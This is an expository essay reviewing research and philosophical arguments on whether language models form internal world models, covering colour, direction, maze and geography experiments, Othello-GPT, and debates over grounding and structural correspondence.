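Patel and Pavlick used four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, which has 175 billion. For directions, they gave the models grids of zeros containing a single 1, whose position determined the right word. A prompt had about 20 labelled grids of various sizes, followed by one without a label. This is a shortened version with simplified grids:

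```
World:
[0 1 0]
[0 0 0]
Answer: north

World:
[0 0 0]
[0 0 1]
[0 0 0]
Answer: east

World:
[0 0 0 0]
[1 0 0 0]
[0 0 0 0]
Answer:
```

The correct continuation is "west", which does not appear in the examples. For colours, the prompts paired names with RGB codes, such as red with (255, 0, 0). They always included the six primary and secondary colours and 57 others from one region of colour space, such as shades of red. The models then had to name colours from outside that region, such as navy blue.

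Colour codes and their names appear together on many web pages, so a model might simply have memorised the pairings. Patel and Pavlick therefore repeated the test in rotated worlds, where every word moves but the relations between the words stay the same, and in random worlds, where the relations change too. For the four main directions, the three kinds of world could look like this:

| Position of the 1 | Original | Rotated | Random |
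|---|---|---|---|
| top | north | east | east |
| right | east | south | west |
| bottom | south | west | north |
| left | west | north | south |

If the examples cover only the top and the right, a model in the original world could label the left edge correctly because it has memorised that west is on the left, or because west is the opposite of east. In the rotated world, the memorised convention gives the wrong answer, but the model can still use the relation to work out that the left edge is north because the right edge is south. In the random world, neither method works. A model that relies on relations should do equally well in the original and rotated worlds and badly in the random one.

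GPT-3's results fit this pattern. The table gives the share of unseen words that each model got right with its first answer:

| Model | Directions: original | Rotated | Random | Colours: original | Rotated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
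| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Guessing among the eight compass directions would score 0.13, so the GPT-2 models showed no real ability on that task. GPT-3 did better, but still got most directions wrong. Some of its errors probably came from misreading the grids, since it scored only 0.43 when the prompt had examples of every direction and only the grid was new. Its score on unseen directions rose to 0.60 when only one of three attempts had to be right. Patel and Pavlick compare this with a guessing rate of 0.13, but three independent guesses would score about 0.33.

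The colour result is harder to interpret. Rotation preserves the distances between RGB codes, and the scoring accepted part of a name, so "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". A model could therefore answer "blue" for navy blue by copying the label of the nearest example, even if it had learned nothing from text about how colours are related. Copying would work in the original and rotated worlds but not in the random one. It cannot produce a full name that is missing from the prompt, and GPT-3 still scored 0.19 when the whole name had to match. But GPT-3 also scored 0.08 on whole names in the random world, where nothing in the prompt could reveal an unseen colour's arbitrary name, so I don't put much weight on these figures.

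GPT-3 also failed when the examples covered only north, south, east and west but the test asked for compounds such as "northeast". It scored 0.12, no better than guessing. It may have failed because the 20 examples used only four labels, which suggests that no others are allowed. When the examples included some compounds, GPT-3 could name other compounds.

The direction results are better evidence than the colour results that GPT-3 had learned relations between words from text and could apply them to an unfamiliar layout. But the relations are simple, and knowing which directions are opposites and their order round the compass is enough to solve the task. Patel and Pavlick examined only the model's answers, so their results rule out memorised pairings as the explanation but don't show how the network produces those answers.

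### Mazes in two formats

If a model builds a map from a description, it should be able to do so from any description it can read. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, tested this by asking four models for the shortest path through a maze, which they presented in one of two text formats. An adjacency list names every pair of connected squares, such as (0,0) and (0,1). A visual grid prints the maze as rows of characters, with "#" for a wall and "." for an open square. The table shows the share of paths the models got right on 50 mazes of each size, when the prompt told them to reason step by step:

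| Model | 5×5 list | 5×5 grid | 7×7 list | 7×7 grid | 9×9 list | 9×9 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The researchers conclude that the models lack robust spatial world models and rely on methods specific to one format. The results are evidence against the idea that models automatically build a map from any description and use it to plan. But a model can fail on a grid when working out the layout, searching for a path or writing down the coordinates. The adjacency list makes the first step unnecessary because it states which squares touch. In a printed grid, the model has to work this out by keeping track of columns, because the square below another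 comes a whole row later in the text.

Two results suggest that reading the grid is a large part of the problem. Step-by-step prompting raised Gemini's score on 5×5 lists from 0.08 to 0.86 but left its score on the grids at 0.34. If the search had been the main difficulty, it should have helped with both formats. The four models also had similar scores on 5×5 grids despite very different scores on lists, which suggests a shared obstacle in the grid format. The way the grid is drawn may be one such obstacle. Walls lie between squares in the list format but fill whole squares in the paper's example grid. Drawing the same maze this way requires extra rows and columns, which changes the coordinates.

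Success with lists is weak evidence for a spatial model too. A model can find a route by matching coordinate pairs, much as a traveller can plan connecting flights from a timetable without knowing where the airports are. Asking the model to convert the grid into a list before solving the maze would help show why it fails on grids. An incorrect list would mean that it had failed to read the grid. If the list were correct and the model then found the path, it would have the abilities it needs but not combine them unless prompted.

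The researchers also asked four questions about distances in one maze, the last of which repeated the first. Gemini usually worked out its answer from scratch, which they take as a sign that it does not build up spatial knowledge. A careful person might also recheck the route, so this is weak evidence against an internal map. Inconsistent answers are stronger evidence. On 5×5 mazes, DeepSeek was right 50% of the time when first asked the question and 84% of the time when asked again. On 9×9 mazes, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 70% to 42%.

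Three of the four models are smaller, cheaper versions, so their makers' strongest models may do better. As with the taxi model trained on Manhattan routes, wrong paths alone cannot show whether a faulty internal map caused them.

### Questions about real places

Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026) report similarly ambiguous results in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*. They asked eight text-only models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, about the directions, distances and borders of 506 British electoral wards. They measured accuracy and consistency, which is how often a model answered both a question and its opposite correctly. For example, it had to answer yes to "Is X west of Y?" and no to "Is X east of Y?"

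Consistency shows when a model favours one answer. A model that always said yes would get half of the yes-or-no questions right but have a consistency of zero. Qwen3-1.7B came close to this, with 49.1% accuracy and 0.3% consistency. Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.0% and 25.7%, not much better than guessing, which would give 50% and 25%. It did much better when given three options, scoring 71.7% and 48.7%, compared with about 33% and 11% for guessing.

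Explicit reasoning raised accuracy on the yes-or-no questions in seven of the eight models, and it raised consistency in all eight. Radouane and colleagues nevertheless describe it as largely ineffective. That description fits the three-option questions, on which Llama's accuracy fell to 50.6% with reasoning.

Some of the errors also depend on what "close" means. The researchers counted wards as close if they were within 47.76 kilometres of each other, but did not give the models this threshold. Llama's yes-or-no answers implied a threshold of about 17 kilometres, a reasonable distance for wards. Scoring its answers by that threshold raised its accuracy on distance by 7.6 percentage points, to 70.0%.

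In another test, Radouane and colleagues added the coordinates, the distance, the compass bearing and the definition of "close" to the prompt. No model improved by more than 1.9 percentage points on average, and yes-or-no accuracy stayed around 50%. They conclude that the models do not connect spatial words with their numerical meaning. I think the result also weakens the first test as evidence about maps. Once the prompt gives the distance and the cut-off, deciding whether two wards are close only requires comparing two numbers. A model that fails at this could fail the original question even if it had an accurate map.

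The researchers also trained linear probes on the activations. In five of the eight models, the probes identified almost perfectly whether a question was about direction, distance, borders or a combination. The wording of the question reveals this, so the result is not evidence that the models represent where the wards are.

### Colour similarity in people and GPT models

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) compared similarity ratings from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people's ratings for colours, musical pitches, loudness levels, consonants, tastes and instrument sounds. The prompts gave colours as hex codes and included three human ratings as examples. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with people's for colour and 0.92 for pitch. The correlation was lowest for instrument sounds, at 0.42 for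 the best model.

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had learned from text alone, whereas GPT-4's training also included images. GPT-4's correlation was higher than the average of the other two by 0.15 for colour, 0.16 for pitch and taste, and 0.14 for consonants. If the images had taught GPT-4 about colour, its advantage should have been largest for colour, so Marjieh and colleagues attribute the improvement to richer training on text.

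The hex codes are again a problem because a model can judge similarity partly from the numbers in them. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023) therefore compared the models with simple colour formulas. They used 93 colours and ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red–green colour blindness.

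They also used a stricter comparison than correlation. Representational similarity analysis pairs red with red from the start. Kawakita and colleagues instead removed the labels and had an algorithm match the two sets of colours using only the differences within each set. It looks for the matching weights Γ that minimise

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ,

where Dᵢⱼ is the difference between colours i and j in one set, D′ₖₗ is the difference between colours k and l in the other, and Γᵢₖ is the weight that pairs i with k. The sum is small when very different colours in one set correspond to very different colours in the other. The researchers then restored the labels and counted how many colours the algorithm had matched with themselves.

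| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | Rank correlation | Colours matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (text and images) | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 (text only) | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red–green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Random matching would get 1.1% right. Kawakita and colleagues infer that neither GPT model simply applied a colour formula to the codes. GPT-4's result is impressive, but some of its advantage over CIELAB may come from the rating scale. People and GPT-4 both rated differences from 0 to 7, which leaves little room to distinguish among very different colours, whereas distances in CIELAB can keep growing. The algorithm compares the sizes of the differences, so a mismatch in scale can cause wrong matches even if the order is much the same. CIELAB scores much closer to GPT-4 on rank correlations, which ignore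 size.

Only the GPT-3.5 result tests what text alone provides, and there the algorithm correctly matched 11 of the 93 colours. Many of its errors paired similar colours. The whole gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can't be attributed to images, because the models also differed in size and in other aspects of their training. GPT-4 matched people slightly less well when the researchers showed it patches of colour instead of hex codes.

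Colour naming gives clearer evidence of learning from language, because the same colour code can have different names in different languages. Russian has separate basic words for darker blue, *siniy*, and lighter blue, *goluboy*. Marjieh and colleagues gave GPT-4 the codes of 330 colour samples and a list of 15 Russian colour words. Its most common answer was *siniy* for 18 samples and *goluboy* for 33. For Russian speakers, the counts were 29 and 26. A formula could not derive this distinction from the codes without information about how Russians use the words. In English, GPT-4's naming agreed with people's better than that of the two text-only models, but less well than two groups of people agreed with each other. It called 46 samples turquoise, while people called 15 turquoise.

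### How strongly words involve the senses

In a broader study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate 4,442 words on 18 scales that psychologists had used with people. Some scales measure emotion or how easy something is to imagine. Others measure how much people experience a thing through each sense or through movements of each part of the body.

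Both models matched people less well on the scales for the senses and movement than on the others. The median correlation on these scales was 0.35 for GPT-3.5 and 0.57 for GPT-4, compared with 0.64 and 0.77 on the rest. On the vision scale, the correlation was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. Across all 18 scales, GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on those most closely related to vision, which Xu and colleagues link to its training on images.

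Marjieh and colleagues found no special gain for colour, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two studies used different tasks. Xu and colleagues asked how much people experience things through sight. A model could rate this well without being able to say whether orange looks more like red or like yellow, and the reverse is also possible. With only two models to compare, neither study can isolate the effect of images. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) reports that GPT-4 gave more human-like sensory ratings than the later GPT-4o, which also takes images. Newer training on several kinds of input therefore does not guarantee a closer match to human ratings.

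Newer models still differ from people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports a large and consistent gap between how 21 recent models and people describe the properties of abstract concepts, though that task is quite different from judging colours.

### People blind from birth

People who have never seen colour can learn a lot about it, much of it presumably through language. Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper reported in 1992 that people with red–green colour blindness arranged colour names in roughly the usual circle, even though they confused some of the colours when they saw them. Armin Saysani and colleagues reported in 2018 that people blind from birth judged the similarity of colour words much as sighted people did. Blind people also often share sighted people's associations, such as red with hot and blue with cold. Jeroen van Paridon and colleagues found in 2021 that static word embeddings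 predicted such associations in both groups, so the statistics of language contain at least some of the information needed to learn them.

In 2019, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked blind and sighted people to compare animals by size, shape, skin texture and colour. The groups largely agreed on everything except colour, although sighted people found colour the easiest property to put into words. If blind people had learned about animals mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. The researchers suggest that they instead infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. A language model may well do better on colour than on the other properties, since its training text probably states many times that flamingos are pink.

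These studies do not show that text alone is enough to learn how colours are related, because blind people have other senses and can discuss the objects they touch with sighted people. Xu and colleagues note that knowledge from touch and other senses can partly substitute for visual knowledge. They also cite an estimate that a person would take 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text, so a model may need far more language than a person does to learn the same relations.

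GPT-4 is a poor counterpart to a blind person because it was trained on images. In the similarity studies, GPT-3.5 received hex codes, while the blind participants judged colour words. A closer comparison would give a text-only model the same words and questions as the blind participants.

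## When an internal representation counts as a world model

A person blind from birth can hold a tomato while someone says that it is red, whereas a text-only model has only the sentence. In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that without this kind of contact with the things words describe, a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) retells a thought experiment by Bender and Koller. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and message each other by telegraph. An octopus taps the undersea cable. It knows no English but is very good at noticing which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders in the other's place. Its replies are plausible, but it has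 never encountered a coconut, so when the islander mentions coconuts, it cannot connect the signal with the fruit. Bender and Koller think language models are in the same position.

Williams points out that the argument is strongest if an internal state can be about coconuts only through some causal or informational link with coconuts. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) survey replies that reject this requirement or argue that language models can meet it. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a word can refer to a thing through a chain of earlier uses, even if the speaker knows almost nothing about it, and that a language model might belong to such a chain. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that meaning comes from a concept's relations to other concepts. For example, "perpetual motion machine" has a meaning although no such machine exists.

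These replies mostly concern the words a model produces rather than what is inside it. A signpost that reads "Rome" refers to the city but contains no model of it. A different reply starts from the internal geometry.

### Whether structure can connect words to things

Anders Søgaard, a co-author of the early studies of colour words and cities and of the later Othello study, answered the octopus thought experiment with an argument from structure. People write about the world they live in, so the relations among word vectors come to resemble the relations among things. If the resemblance is close enough, those relations could determine which word goes with which thing without anyone pointing the things out. In much the same way, one can match an unlabelled street plan to a city by its shape.

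An experiment by Kawakita and colleagues is close to a test of this idea. They used an algorithm to match two sets of colours without using their labels. The algorithm mostly failed with the text-only GPT-3.5, whose similarity judgements were too coarse to identify individual shades.

Even a perfect structural match can leave open which point in a representation stands for which thing. If a model represents the twelve months as evenly spaced points on a circle, there are 24 ways to match points to months that keep neighbouring months next to each other, because one can turn the circle by any number of months and also reverse it. Irregular structures can avoid this ambiguity. The cities of Europe are spaced so unevenly that only one way of pairing them with points on a map gets all the distances right.

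There is a more general objection, which the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's theory of perception. Structure is cheap. Take any set of words with a relation R among them, such as having similar vectors. Take equally many objects of any kind and pair each word with an object, so that f(a) is the object paired with word a. Then define a relation S among the objects by the rule

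S(f(a), f(b)) holds exactly when R(a, b) holds.

The objects now have the same structure as the words because we chose the relations between them to match. Suppose the vectors for Paris and Rome are close together and the vector for Tokyo is far from both. We can pair the three cities with a spoon, a fork and a teapot, and count only the spoon and the fork as related. The vectors then match these three objects as well as they match the cities' locations.

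One way to narrow the definition of a world model is to count only relations that exist whether or not anyone has named the objects, such as distance over the ground. If an internal representation precisely matches such a relation across many objects, the match is unlikely to be an accident. A random ordering of ten cities would match their west-to-east order about once in 3.6 million tries.

Precision is less help in ruling out a rival structure that resembles the intended one. The vectors for cities match geographic distances, but they also match how often the cities' names occur together in text, which is correlated with distance. Williams regards this as the main difficulty. A model might use only the statistics of words such as "turquoise" and "navy", and its activations would still resemble the space of colours because those statistics do. To decide between the two structures, Williams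 looks at what the system does with the structure it has.

### What it means to use a map

Here Williams draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that a structural correspondence can make something a representation only if the system exploits that correspondence.

Suppose a walker with a 1:25,000 map has to choose between two routes. One measures 4 centimetres on the paper and the other 7, so they are 1 kilometre and 1.75 kilometres long on the ground, and she takes the shorter one. This is a case of exploitation for two reasons. First, her choice depends on the distances on the paper, so she would have taken the other route if the map had shown it as shorter. Williams calls this causal sensitivity. Second, she saves time because those distances match the ground, and the worse the match, the more often she would pick the longer route. Williams calls this success relevance.

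A coffee stain on the same sheet might match the outline of Iceland exactly. That is also a structural correspondence, but the walker ignores it, so it doesn't affect where she goes. Millière and Buckner (2024) give a similar warning about probes in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*. If you throw block letters that spell a word into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

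The walker can also use the map without using its distances. If someone asks which district a church is in, she can read the district's name off the map, and her answer would be the same even if every distance on it were wrong. A language model that had only country labels would be in the same position. Editing the labels would change its answers, so the model would be using them, but it would not be using the distances between activations. Williams therefore asks for evidence that a model is sensitive to relations between activations, and does not accept evidence about single activations as a substitute.

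Rats may have a map that meets the full standard. Each place cell in a rat's hippocampus is most active when the animal is in a particular spot, and cells for adjacent spots tend to be active together. In several models of route planning, the animal runs the network of place cells while standing still and uses the connections between cells to find the shortest way to a goal.

Williams's best example of causal sensitivity in language models concerns capitals. Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick found that some models answer a question about Poland's capital by adding a vector to the activation, which turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector to other countries' activations, it tended to promote those countries' capitals, such as Beijing for China. The vector had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams suggests that the network computes the offset between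 a country and its capital and reuses it, but he calls this idea speculative. The network would then be sensitive to a relation between names, rather than one of distance or direction.

### Whose success counts

Success relevance is harder to establish for a text-only model, because its inputs and outputs are all text and it never has to move through space. One could describe its task as answering questions correctly or as predicting the next token, and the same answer can succeed under one description and fail under the other.

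Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that few people hear about it. A model trained before the move still answers "Warsaw". The model has failed if its task is to name the capital, but it has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write, because most people still write "Warsaw".

To choose between the descriptions, Williams borrows another idea from Shea, that a system's task depends on what shaped its behaviour. Frogs snap at small dark flying things, and the habit persisted because those things were usually flies, which feed the frog. The frog's task is therefore to catch food, and a frog that catches a pellet has made a mistake. Training shapes a language model's behaviour as evolution shaped the frog's. Pre-training rewards the model for assigning high probability to the token that came next, even where the text is false. Many models are then trained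 further on human ratings, and raters mark answers down for being false or unhelpful. On this view, a model with only pre-training has the task of predicting text, and a model also trained on ratings can have the task of getting facts right. Millière and Buckner report a similar argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière.

This seems to overstate the contrast. Raters, too, judge text, and they would reward "Warsaw" if they had not heard about Kraków. Their ratings would also have to concern the relevant subject, since feedback on recipes and cover letters probably does little to give a code for latitude the function of tracking latitude.

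The task of predicting text also does not determine what a model represents internally. Williams grants that a model could use an accurate representation of the world as a step towards predicting text. For example, to continue a passage by a narrator who is bad at geography, it might start from the true capitals and then alter them. Gurnee and Tegmark found their maps in Llama-2 models, which had been trained only to predict text, so any real-world map these models use would have to be such a step.

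Williams proposes an experiment to find out which correspondence a model uses. Researchers would change the geometry of a layer to fit the world better, separately change it to fit the statistics of text better, and see which change improves performance more. The experiment requires cases where the geometry that fits the world differs from the geometry that fits text. For example, Australia probably appears more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra, and Nigeria more often with Lagos than with its capital, Abuja. To test a map, researchers could use Windsor, Ontario, which is across a river from Detroit but more than 300 kilometres from Toronto. If text associates Windsor more with Toronto, they could move Windsor's activation towards each city and compare the effects on sentences about Windsor's surroundings.

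Chen and colleagues came closest to this by pushing city activations towards and away from their true coordinates. Williams has two reservations about their experiment. First, they scored the models by whether the country was correct, but neither model had been trained on human ratings, so they should have measured the probability of the answer. Second, they changed only the fit with geography and did not compare it with the fit to word statistics.

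### How much a world model has to do

Not every representation of the world counts as a model of it, and definitions differ widely in how much they require. Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul define world models as structure-preserving representations of entities, relations and processes in the real world, in an efficient form that supports relevant behaviour. The last condition means that a model has to be judged relative to a task. The London Underground diagram keeps the order of stations and the connections between lines but distorts distances, so it is a good model for changing trains but a poor one for deciding whether to walk. Similarly, a language model that only has to say which country a town is in would not need to represent the town's location any more precisely.

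Millière and Buckner build on this definition to propose a deliberately undemanding one. They count a representation as a world model if it preserves structure and the system's success depends on it. They think Othello-GPT has a world model in this sense, and say it is more controversial whether ordinary language models do.

They also insist that a real representation must be capable of being wrong, and they describe a way to check. When a model makes an error, such as their example of writing a plural verb after a singular subject, researchers look at whether the internal state had the wrong value, then correct it and see whether the error disappears. The taxi model trained on random walks through Manhattan is a spatial example. Correcting its location code made illegal turns rarer, so the network can reasonably be described as having misrepresented the taxi's location.

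Mitchell has a stricter standard, a compressed model that captures causes and can be run forward, and she applies it to Othello in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. She was not impressed by the first Othello study, because a nonlinear probe might have computed the board state itself. The success of linear probes changed her mind about that, and she and some collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed. She accepts that the network's representation of the board is causal and relevant to its task, but not that anyone has shown it to be abstract or efficient. If the network relies on a large collection of local rules, she thinks it resembles Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions well by adding circles to circles. Such rules would be hard to adapt to a ten-by-ten board.

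Mitchell places the geography in word embeddings at the level of a map in Jacob Andreas's ranking of models. The ability to keep track of who is doing what in a story might count as an orrery, because it follows changes without representing their causes. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, she says she knows of little evidence for anything like a simulator. She also finds all such comparisons puzzling, because a map needs someone to read it and it is unclear what does the reading inside a brain or a network.

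Many cognitive scientists use "world model" to mean a model that can be run forward to simulate what would happen, and even the best of the small networks fall short of this. Millière and Buckner find no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out future moves in order to choose one. The taxi model's goal compass points towards the destination, and the model can follow it without rehearsing the route. Current language models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, but these steps alone do not show that the model has simulated anything. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the validity of such steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is right.

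Another proposed requirement is fine perceptual detail, which *Rethinking the Simulation vs. Rendering Dichotomy* (Luo, Gao and Deng, 2025) argues is needed for flexible spatial reasoning. But people with aphantasia report that they cannot form mental images at will, and many of them do about as well as others at mentally rotating objects. This suggests that a schematic model of positions and shapes is enough.

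Luo and colleagues interpret aphantasia differently. They cite evidence that the brain regions for spatial processing and object recognition exchange information and that both contribute to what people see. They also cite a study of 12 people who developed aphantasia after brain damage. In every case, the damage affected regions connected to an area involved in visual imagery, while the prefrontal regions that Luo and colleagues associate with monitoring perception had no significant damage. They infer that the detailed representation survives and still supports the reasoning, and that only its conversion into conscious images fails.

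This is a hypothesis about how people do it, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that machines might do it differently. Their evidence that language models lack spatial competence comes from models that accept images as input. Those models fail at mental rotation and at taking another viewpoint despite the visual detail in their training, so a lack of pictures cannot fully explain the failures. People blind from birth also find their way around without visual detail, although touch, hearing and movement supply other kinds of detail. The argument is most plausible for tasks that depend on exact shapes, such as judging whether a sofa will go round a corner, and least plausible for knowing that Oslo is north of Rome.

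### Degrees of understanding

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) replaces the single threshold with three levels of understanding. A network has conceptual understanding when it uses a single internal feature to represent many descriptions of one thing. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects such features to represent facts, or tracks facts as they change. It has principled understanding when it replaces many memorised facts with a compact mechanism that generates them.

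Their example of a concept is a feature that researchers at Anthropic found in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. This shows that the feature influences what the model writes, but the experiment does not test whether the feature carries information about where the bridge is. Connecting the bridge with San Francisco would belong to the next level, because that is a fixed fact. Othello-GPT is their main example of tracking facts that change. It seems to update the board using many local rules, which would keep at least that process from the top level.

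An advantage of this scheme is that one network can be at several levels at once. Beckmann and Queloz expect sophisticated mechanisms and crude shortcuts to coexist, as they seem to in Othello-GPT, so the useful question is which mechanism handles a given task. The disadvantage is that the word "understanding" already applies at the lowest level, where critics would say the network has only sorted its inputs.

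Beckmann and Queloz compare a network trained on random games with one trained on championship games. Distant squares had more influence on the championship network's predicted moves, which they take as a sign that it grasps the board as a system. But this network also predicted illegal moves more often and did badly with random moves, which counts against their reading. The influence of distant squares may reflect expert strategy, or merely correlations between squares in the championship games.

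### Four tests applied to five cases

The definitions combine four criteria in different ways. The first is that a property of the world can be decoded from the network's activations. The second is that relations among activations correspond to relations in the world. The third is that the network uses the representation to produce its output. The fourth is that the representation remains reliable when conditions change, for example when the input has an unusual form or the network has to continue from an unfamiliar state.

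| Case | Decodable | Corresponding in structure | Used | Reliable in new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour words | yes | weakly | not tested | weakly |
| Real places | yes | by region; finer map disputed | disputed | doubtful |
| Described layouts | if stated; weakly if inferred | mostly not | disputed | no |
| Othello (random games) | yes | discs yes, grid disputed | yes | yes, on the same board |
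| Manhattan (random walks) | yes | mostly | yes | partly |

For colour words, the structural match is weak because comparisons of the whole representation space with human vision give low scores, though a small part of the space may match better. The match is also weaker for unusual colour names. The entry for use is "not tested" because the intervention in a text-only model used hex codes, not colour words.

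Probes trained without any towns from one country still place that country's towns in roughly the right part of the world, so the model's representation of real places contains more than separate country labels. Overlapping regional features could produce the same result, so whether the model has a finer map remains in dispute. Whether the model uses such a map is also in dispute, because editing city activations changes the predicted country, which would also happen if the model had only country labels. The representation's reliability looks doubtful because unrelated tokens before a place name make its location harder to decode.

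Described layouts do worst. Tehenan and colleagues found that only left and right were near opposites, and their steering may only have made a particular word more likely. The last entry is "no" because models that could solve mazes given as lists mostly failed on printed grids, though they may have misread the grids.

The disputed entry for Othello concerns the arrangement of the squares. Beckmann and Queloz repeated the analysis of probe directions and found a clearer grid than the original study had. They argue that an ordinary program would not need to store neighbouring squares near each other, so the grid is a sign that the network mirrors the board. They also note that some board structure appears even with random projections of the moves, and that they did not test whether the network uses the grid. The edits to single discs don't test this either. They show that the network treats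 D5 as a neighbour of C5, but it could do that through rules stored in its weights, wherever the codes for the two squares lie. The network gets its last entry because it plays legally from positions that no real game can reach, but this is not evidence about other boards.

The structural entry for Manhattan is "mostly" because the model's response to a move usually pointed to the correct next intersection. Reliability is only partial because the model stops tracking its location correctly on long rides. The models trained on shortest routes would get a "no" for reliability.

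### Disputes about facts and about the word "model"

Experiments could settle several of these disagreements. They could test whether the distances between city activations affect what a language model writes, and whether moving those activations to fit geography helps more than moving them to fit word statistics. They could also test whether Othello-GPT has a compact procedure alongside its local rules.

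Other disagreements would remain after all the experiments. Two people could accept every entry in the Othello row and still disagree about whether to call the board code a world model, as Millière and Buckner do and Mitchell does not. They would be disagreeing about how to use a term, but the choice has consequences. A representation that the network uses is enough for someone who wants to read or edit the network's state, but someone who wants to predict how a system will cope with a situation unlike its training data needs to know whether the representation is general and can be run forward, and may be misled if "world model" covers both kinds of representation.

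The sceptics' best argument is that the clear successes all come from small, closed worlds, with far denser data than ordinary text provides. In ordinary language models, the world map in the activations is less accurate than one based only on each place's country. Word statistics explain much of the map's geometry, and nobody has shown that the model uses distances on it. Calling this a world model leads people to expect planning and sound answers to hypothetical questions, which the evidence does not support.

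Those who see world models in these networks can reply that the sceptics rely too much on how the networks were trained. Millière and Buckner call it a fallacy to infer that a system does nothing but predict tokens from the fact that it learned by predicting them. Othello-GPT and the taxi model learned that way, yet both use a representation of their worlds. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an ordinary language model, uses the geometry of its representation of position in a line to decide when to break the line. Human knowledge is patchy too, and most people would not have a world model of the city they live in if such a model had to be complete, consistent and fully runnable. Mitchell thinks that people probably combine abstract models with rules of thumb, and that they form abstract models partly because they cannot store as many rules as a large network can.
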